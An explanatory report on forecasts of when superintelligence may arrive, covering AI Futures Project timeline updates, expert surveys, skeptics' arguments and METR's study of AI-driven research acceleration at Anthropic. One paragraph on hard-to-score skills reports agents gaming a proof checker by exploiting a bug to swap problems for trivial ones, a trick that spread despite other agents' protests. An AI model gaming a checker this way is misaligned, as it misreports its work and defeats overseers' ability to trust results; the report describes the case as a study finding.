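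The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one its writers thought most likely for the arrival of superintelligence, but their median estimates were later. Many readers mistook the title for a prediction that superintelligence would probably arrive by 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, while other team members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one that moves faster than about four in five of the futures the team expected.

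With Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a "superhuman coder", a milestone somewhat beyond the Automated Coder, then moved from January 2027 in the earlier model to December 2031 in the December 2025 model. Most of this shift came from corrections to the model rather than from slower AI progress than expected. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. The earlier model didn't account for the fact that software improvements tend to get harder to find, and it had a bug that exaggerated early speed-ups. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, the need for chips to run experiments added another, and changes to other estimates added one more.

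In 2026 the forecasters moved their dates earlier again. The table shows their median dates for the arrival of an Automated Coder, after they adjusted the model's results using their own judgment.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

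New evidence played a larger part in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), which reported that new models had kept up the fast growth in time horizons seen since 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Their median forecasts for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The medians don't show how uncertain the forecasters were. According to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, in August Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030.

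The team also compared events with its story. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison is useful because the writers made their predictions in advance, but the mid-2027 date depends on progress continuing at the same fraction of the predicted pace.

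### The forecasts of November 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their dates again on November 10, less than three months after their August update. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and gives a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

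The largest single reason was METR's study of Anthropic, from which the team calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In the *AI 2027* story, AI reaches this level of effect five months later. The team then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
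| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

These estimates are close together but not independent, because several rely on recent evidence about one company. An error in METR's estimate, or an unusually good few months at Anthropic, would move more than one of them in the same direction. Most of the methods also leave out the further speed-up that better AI would bring, which would make their dates too late.

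The February 2027 date is the weakest. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% in the August model. The team discarded the simulations that had missed it and forecast from the rest. This is sensible if the model is basically right, but a result so unlikely under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong, in which case the remaining simulations may be wrong too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

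Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but slightly too far. He puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks the METR study should not have changed so many minds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar acceleration for months.

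### What other early forecasters expect

Several prominent people now give dates in the same few years, but for different milestones. Shane Legg of Google DeepMind uses the least demanding one. Since 2001 he has given a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028. On November 25, 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026). By "minimal AGI" he means a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Such a system could fall far short of a SAR, since a typical person cannot do AI research.

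Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, said on October 22 that AGI was two to three years away, or between late 2028 and late 2029 (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026). He has a demanding standard for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). Few humans could pass that test, so his date is not necessarily more cautious than Legg's.

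Patel expects an even higher milestone by 2030, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, and considers it plausible as early as 2027. He calls this superintelligence, but it is closer to TED-AI because the AI would only have to equal the experts.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is forecasting something closer to ASI in the full sense. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on November 16, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He described AI "much better than humans at almost everything", which people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Although he thinks this is less likely than not within the year, his threshold is so high that his forecast is in some ways the boldest of these.

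Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects much slower change, compared their estimates of the probability of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo's estimate was over 50% and Erdil's was about 20%, even though Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

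## The case that it is decades away or cannot be dated

Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI to keep improving before then. In the debate with Kokotajlo that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil predicted that during 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed. His timeline has shortened since 2025, when he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI would take about another three decades.

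People who think superintelligence is decades away mostly accept that AI will keep improving. But they think at least one step toward it needs something that faster thinking can't supply, such as a new power station or the result of a long experiment.

### Four pathways and seven frictions

*From AGI to ASI* describes four pathways from AGI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up today's methods with more chips, more data and larger models. They could find a new paradigm, meaning a design or training method very different from today's. Many AGIs could work together as a superintelligent group. Or AI could improve recursively by speeding up the research that produces its successors.

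The same report lists seven frictions that might slow or stop progress, but leaves open how large each one is. The table matches them with the pathways they would slow most. The report states some of these links directly, and others follow from its descriptions of the pathways.

| Friction | Pathways it would slow most | What might offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs short | Scaling | Simulations, AI-generated data, methods that need less data |
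| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Scaling, large groups of AGIs | More efficient software, income from AI |
| Today's kind of neural network isn't enough | Scaling | A new paradigm |
| Research gets harder | New paradigms, recursive improvement | AI researchers |
| AI can't form new basic concepts | Scaling, recursive improvement | Groups of AGIs, learning directly from the world |
| Nobody can score general superhuman ability | Recursive improvement | Tests that AI writes, open-ended goals |
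| People deliberately slow AI down | All four | Competition between companies and countries |

Progress can happen on all four pathways at once, so a friction on one of them would probably not delay superintelligence by decades. A shortage of text, for example, would not stop millions of copies of an existing AGI from working together. A delay of decades would require several frictions together or one that affects every pathway, such as a deliberate slowdown. A serious accident or a public backlash could lead to such a slowdown, although *From AGI to ASI* says that rules aligned across countries may be unrealistic.

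### Skills that are hard to score

AI learns fastest on tasks where a computer can check its work, and a negotiation is much harder to check than a proof. *From AGI to ASI* calls this difficulty the evaluation problem. It could stall recursive improvement, since developers can't select better systems if they can't tell which ones are better. The problem gets worse above human level, because there are no human answers to compare against.

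Automatic grading can fail even in mathematics. In a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues, a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott, but could not stop the others. Although broad goals such as scientific progress may be harder to cheat at, they give an AI much less to learn from because successes are rare and take a long time to confirm.

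Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, discussed these limits with three researchers. According to 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news article about the conversation, they considered what the most likely reason would be if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to poor judgment. Each new model impresses people at first and then starts to seem dull, and he thinks this cycle may repeat more often than people expect. Schulman was describing how his own forecast could fail, since he predicts that AI will surpass top experts at all computer-based cognitive work in three to four years.

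Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, distinguishes research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the goal beforehand. His example is the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to solve intelligence through games when Alec Radford chose to train a model to predict text. O'Neill attributes that choice to intuition, and no existing metric would have favored it.

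### Knowledge from the physical world

Language models got most of their knowledge from human-written text, and *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Developers can generate more text with AI. Repeated training on unfiltered output tends to make models worse, but a model can also use extra computation to improve its answers and then learn from the better ones. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play at chess and Go in a similar way. Developers can also produce as much simulated data as their chips allow.

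This works only where the simulation is accurate, and nobody can accurately simulate a new organism or the weather over long periods. If mastering some branch of medicine took ten rounds of three-year trials, each depending on the results of the last, it would take 30 years even if an AI designed every trial in a second. Beren Millidge, another of the researchers in Patel's discussion, thought a lasting gap between simulation and reality was the most likely reason for a delay. AI could then excel on every benchmark and still have little effect outside the computer.

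Alexander Lerchner, who helped write *From AGI to ASI*, suspects a deeper limit, the "abstraction barrier". An AI trained on human ideas may be good at recombining them but unable to form fundamentally new ones. The report imagines a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science that existed before Newton. The report considers it highly improbable that such a model would reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. This is a harder version of Hassabis's 1911 test, and so far only a thought experiment. The AI proofs of 2026 don't settle the matter, because a proof can be new without introducing a new basic concept.

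If Lerchner is right, an AI would have to discover concepts from raw observations and check them against the world, and recursive improvement would slow to the pace of experimental science.

### Chips, energy and money

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.5, rising investment 2.5 and more efficient algorithms 3, for a combined factor of 11.25.

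Investment is the hardest of these to sustain. Ten more years of growth at this rate would multiply annual spending by 2.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 9,500. Even from a start of $100 billion a year, spending would reach several times the annual output of the world economy. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take if investment stopped growing, and how long it would take if algorithms also stopped improving.

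| What keeps improving | Growth per year | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, investment and algorithms | About 10x | 3 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 4.5x | 4.6 years |
| Chips only | 1.5x | 17 years |

If investment stopped growing, each thousandfold increase would therefore take less than two years longer. Economic limits support a date decades away only if algorithms also stop improving, or if superintelligence needs vastly more compute than today's systems use. Algorithms might stop improving if researchers lacked the chips to test new ideas.

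Electricity supply is growing more slowly than any of these factors. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centers to reach 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 gigawatts in 2024, or growth of about 17% a year. Computing power can grow faster than that for a while, because new chips do more work per watt and AI can take capacity from other uses. Developers also have to move data between thousands of chips, and as models grow, this can take longer than the calculations.

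### Harder research

Most fields need more and more researchers to keep progressing at the same rate. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that sustaining Moore's law, the exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows this pattern, the returns to research, $r$, could be too low for an intelligence explosion.

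The report answers that it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after about 15 months. But this only increases the amount of thinking, and the researchers would still have to wait for their experiments.

Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists a July 2026 report on a related problem, which is that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI takes over research. A rule from computing called Amdahl's law gives a sense of how large the effect might be. If a share $s$ of a project has to happen in sequence, and $n$ workers split the rest evenly, they finish faster than one worker by a factor of

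$$\frac{1}{s + \frac{1-s}{n}}$$

When $s$ is 0.1, a hundred workers are 9.2 times as fast as one, and a million are only 10 times as fast. Faster minds would shorten any thinking in the sequential part, but not a training run that takes two months on the available chips.

Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, doubts that more research output means more progress. Individual researchers have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. He thinks AI could make this worse, because researchers who use similar models may converge on similar ideas. He suspects it is too early to tell whether this will hold back the AI companies.

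### Does automated AI research lead to everything else?

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) challenges the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). TED-AI would also have to match the best doctors, managers and diplomats, and people who expect superintelligence late usually argue that this requires data from outside AI research. METR's study of Anthropic covers only the speed of AI research, so people who already expected progress to stop at this step have no reason to change their minds because of it. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible for "fuzzy" tasks but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side. He also doubts that AI labor explains most of the speed-up METR found.

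Tadepalli is right about what the study covers, but the study can still affect the final date. If a SAR arrives five years earlier than expected and the next step still takes as long as expected, TED-AI also arrives five years earlier. The date would stay the same only if the missing data takes a fixed time to collect and collection doesn't depend on having a SAR.

People who expect early arrival reply that AIs that are better at research would remove the bottleneck. Patel agrees that today's models can't automate all white-collar work, because they lack basic learning abilities, but he expects automated research to improve how AI learns. Tom Davidson's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (Forethought, 2026) argues that an intelligence explosion could continue despite a shortage of data, and even if AI excelled only in the lab. AI companies also get a lot of data from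 their users, who bring them problems from every profession.

Human careers give some support to this reply. A person can become a leading surgeon or negotiator within a few decades, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people do would need no more experience than that, and its copies could gather it in parallel and share it. The argument is weaker for ASI, since no human career shows how much experience it would take to far exceed the best people. It also depends on AI researchers being able to invent such a learner. O'Neill worries that this will require a new paradigm that current systems can't discover, in which case progress would stall before the bottleneck disappeared.

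Narayanan doubts an earlier step. He points out that at many companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet the companies still need software engineers and release products only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with AI doing every task that people can specify and people doing the hard-to-define work in between. The precedent is reasonable, but it involves AI that still needs people for that work, and a SAR by definition would not.

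### What the LEAP panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and members of the public. The experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

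Panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
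- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the same summary describes the threshold as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", which is a higher bar. If panelists had this bar in mind, they would presumably have given earlier dates for the lower one.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming that happens, the chance is 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60% for those years.

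| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The even-odds date is therefore after 2050, and a straight line between the last two rows puts it at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, which may reflect different experts' views. The summary's heading gives 2050 without clearly stating the condition, so readers could easily mistake it for the even-odds date. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was slightly earlier, 2047.

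These are dates for AGI, and a system that met the definition could still be worse than one in ten professionals. ASI would come later, though perhaps not much later if an intelligence explosion followed. The forecasts are also for when people will agree that a system qualifies, which they might argue about for years. Some of the remaining 20% may therefore come from experts who expect AGI this century but don't expect most of the panel to recognize it. Definitions can matter even more. The AI Futures Project notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined AGI.

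The panel answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR studied Anthropic, and its short-term forecasts already look slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress and that superforecasters had done worse. This is only weak evidence that 2050 is too late, because software benchmarks don't measure most of the obstacles that could cause a long delay.

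### Doing without a date

Other researchers think nobody can say when superintelligence will arrive. *Against radical skepticism about future technologies* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, who calls the claim that AI will probably be smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". The claim relies on machines that build smarter machines, but she argues that nobody can specify the operations this would take, because anyone who could would already have built such a machine.

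Häggström replies that if nobody could predict a technology without knowing how to build it, nobody could ever predict a new one. Hattiangadi's premise also seems too strong, since the programmers of chess engines built something that plays better than they do without knowing which moves it should make. Her argument is stronger if she means that we can't tell from a trend in chips or benchmark scores what level of either is needed for superintelligence. That would count equally against a confident forecast of 2060.

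*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts can't have a track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know how much to trust their forecasts. Experts disagree widely even about narrower events. In a 2025 survey, a year before OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

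*From AGI to ASI* also expresses caution about relying on a median date, because small differences in growth rates compound. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it will be 10 billion times as large in ten years. If it grows fourfold a year, it will be about a million times as large, a difference of roughly 10,000 times. The report recommends that forecasters maintain several models and keep updating their estimates of investment, chip supply and algorithmic efficiency. It also recommends that they measure how much AI research is done by AI, and look for regularities that would show early on whether recursive improvement will level off. Because new paradigms are nearly impossible to predict, it suggests studying theoretical limits that would apply to any kind of AI.

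*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates claims about the direction of AI from claims about its speed and scale. Someone could accept that AI will eventually do most AI research without having a view on whether this will take three years or thirty.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. His policy advice doesn't depend on when superintelligence might arrive. He would regulate the point at which AI builds its successors in a closed loop without people, which he considers a more important and practical target than superintelligence or computing power. People would not have to approve every task, but they would need to be involved at enough points to oversee the whole process. Regulators would need access to AI companies'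 internal research to know whether a company was breaking the rule.

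## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasters who expect superintelligence soon and those who expect it later mostly agree that AI now writes much of the code at the leading AI companies. They disagree about how much faster those companies progress as a result, and the companies hold most of the relevant data. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed some of it. Their figures range from no significant speed-up to a 12-fold one, partly because they describe different things.

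### Faster tasks, faster researchers and faster progress

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and the other 20 reading results, talking to colleagues and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest, the same work takes 22 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast.

The researcher still has to test ideas on a limited number of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, combines the two using a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

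$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

$L$ is research labor and $C$ is the computing power available for experiments. If $C$ stays the same and researchers work 1.8 times as fast, they improve the software about 1.4 times as fast (1.8<sup>0.55</sup>).

Effective compute also grows because companies train models on more and better chips, and making researchers faster doesn't supply those chips. The growth rates in *From AGI to ASI* imply that better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms improve 1.4 times as fast and the rest doesn't speed up, overall progress is about 1.2 times as fast (0.55 + 0.45 × 1.4).

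| What gets faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Writing code | 10 |
| The researcher | 1.8 |
| Software progress | 1.4 |
| Overall progress | 1.2 |

A programmer who reports a factor of 10 and an evaluator who reports 1.2 could therefore both be right about the same company.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the pace of overall AI progress on its own. Software would have to improve about two to three times as fast. Cotra treats labor and experiments as equally important, so the speed-up in labor has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which may raise the requirement to about ten times. Researchers would then have to do ten days of work, including all their reading and thinking, every day. Hiring ten times as many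 people would achieve much less, because they would get in each other's way.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Cotra was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

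The main measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing the other evidence, it concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the historical rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

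A single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the results for public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including unreleased internal models rules this out and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But there may have been both a jump and a lasting change in pace. A LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. On that reading, part of the year's gain came from a one-time step, and the continuing speed-up is smaller than the headline estimate.

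Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders have to take this well-informed guess largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions include the reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause and the analysis of bottlenecks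 that might stop the acceleration. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

Anthropic's own estimates were similar. The public version of its August risk report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. These estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that applies when progress reaches twice its earlier pace and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed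 with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

### From twice as fast to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the doubling came from AI. Lifland and colleagues put the answer at 1.7. This is the result if one treats the causes of the speed-up as factors that multiply, and gives AI 80% of the total on a logarithmic scale:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74 \qquad 2^{0.2} \approx 1.15 \qquad 1.74 \times 1.15 \approx 2$$

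AI then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.74, and everything else by a factor of 1.15. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra progress instead would give 1.8, so how the speedup is divided matters little compared with the two inputs.

| Overall speed-up | AI-driven part if AI's share is 80% | AI-driven part if AI's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
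| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

All four overall speed-ups are within the range that wouldn't surprise METR. At the low end, the part due to AI is close to the speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and the new forecasts would have much less support. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend heavily on METR's central estimates of both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it.

### Why staff reports conflict

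In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat system, employees used emoji to report how much the latest model had sped up their work. The reported speed-up reached a factor of 12 in October 2026, close to the factor of ten that Cotra's calculation requires. METR treats these polls as very loose evidence.

For *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its headcount.

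Tadepalli converts both answers to a speed-up in labor of about 1.3. With Greenblatt's formula, the first conversion works as follows. Losing 30% of the computing power multiplies software progress by 0.7<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 0.85. To make up for this, researchers would have to work $s$ times as fast, where

$$s^{0.55} \times 0.7^{0.45} = 1, \quad\text{so}\quad s \approx 1.34$$

Tadepalli's headcount figures fit a rule in which doubling everyone's speed is worth as much as having four times as many people. A team that would give up 40% of its members to keep AI values it as much as having 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as many people. Under the rule, that is equivalent to working about 1.29 times as fast, because 1.29 is roughly the square root of 1.67.

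The same rules show how extreme the Anthropic poll results are. If AI made its researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, or 98% of its researchers, than give up frontier AI. With a 12-fold speedup, the figures would be about 95% and 99%. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

The gap could have several causes. When people think about how fast they work, they tend to remember the tasks on which AI helped most. Tadepalli wrote a review of METR's study in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full week without AI, but doesn't claim to be five times as productive in general. The wording may also influence the answers, since someone willing to report being "12x" as productive might hesitate to say "1,100% more". METR (2026) made related criticisms of an earlier Anthropic survey in its May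 review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse response options, and noted its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

OpenAI's question compares frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 figure leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. This probably explains only a small part of the disagreement, since METR's baseline period ended in October 2025, shortly before GPT-5.2 appeared. Few researchers have worked with 30% less computing power and no frontier model, so their answers are also guesses. But a question about trade-offs at least makes people consider what else limits their work. Tadepalli expects the true speed-up at Anthropic to be slightly above 1.3.

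Counts of activity are an even weaker measure of progress. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day its human researchers do. In an earlier document, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from matching such measures. The agents are also unreliable at some important tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained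 models.

### More chips for experiments

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but came to suspect that METR had given too little weight to computing power. METR ruled out training compute, which goes into the models that the company builds, as the main cause. But researchers use separate computing power to test ideas at a smaller scale. Tadepalli points out that METR did not rule out growth in this experimental compute, and that Cotra assumed in her calculation that it had stayed on trend.

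Anthropic had a strong reason to raise its computing power for experiments above the trend. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so each extra chip becomes more valuable. In Greenblatt's model, raising this computing power to twice its trend level would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI gave researchers no additional help. The smaller labor speed-up that OpenAI's survey implies would contribute another factor of 1.10 to 1.12, for a combined speed-up of about 1.4. That is well below 2, but it equals METR's estimate for all developers. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, which would reduce the AI-driven speed-up from 1.7 to below 1.4.

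This argument's weakness is that it addresses what Anthropic ought to have done. Experiments compete for chips with training runs and paying customers, and a company that wants twice as many chips may not be able to get them. METR also saw internal data that Tadepalli did not, including training compute in several areas, and the redacted evidence may contain good reasons for its 80%. Tadepalli's explanation is plausible, but it depends on a figure that Anthropic has not published.

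If Anthropic bought more chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also caused the acceleration indirectly. An explanation of the past year could reasonably credit AI with both the direct and indirect effects. The distinction matters for forecasting, because a company can copy a better AI researcher at once but has to buy, power and install every additional chip. A speed-up that depends on more chips would fade when supply ran short, while one that came from better AI could continue for longer.

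### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

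A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). Both statements could be true. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI might be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its old pace. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later models in mind. But the October statement came with measurements, which are stronger evidence about the size of an effect than a remark in an interview.

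Google's public models had been far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but within six months, by November, they were competitive again. Tadepalli argues that if AI assistance were now the main driver of progress, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. Google's recovery is evidence against a lead that keeps growing, but it doesn't show that AI assistance has little effect. Google's enormous computing resources may have helped it catch up, and companies can hold back their best models, so the gap between public models may not match the gap between internal ones.

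### OpenAI's pretraining record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, provides a different kind of evidence, OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it further, and it is low when the model assigns a high probability to what actually comes next. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is the number of equally likely options that would carry the same uncertainty as the model's prediction.

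*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen material from OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year at first and then by about 14% a year. METR notes that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

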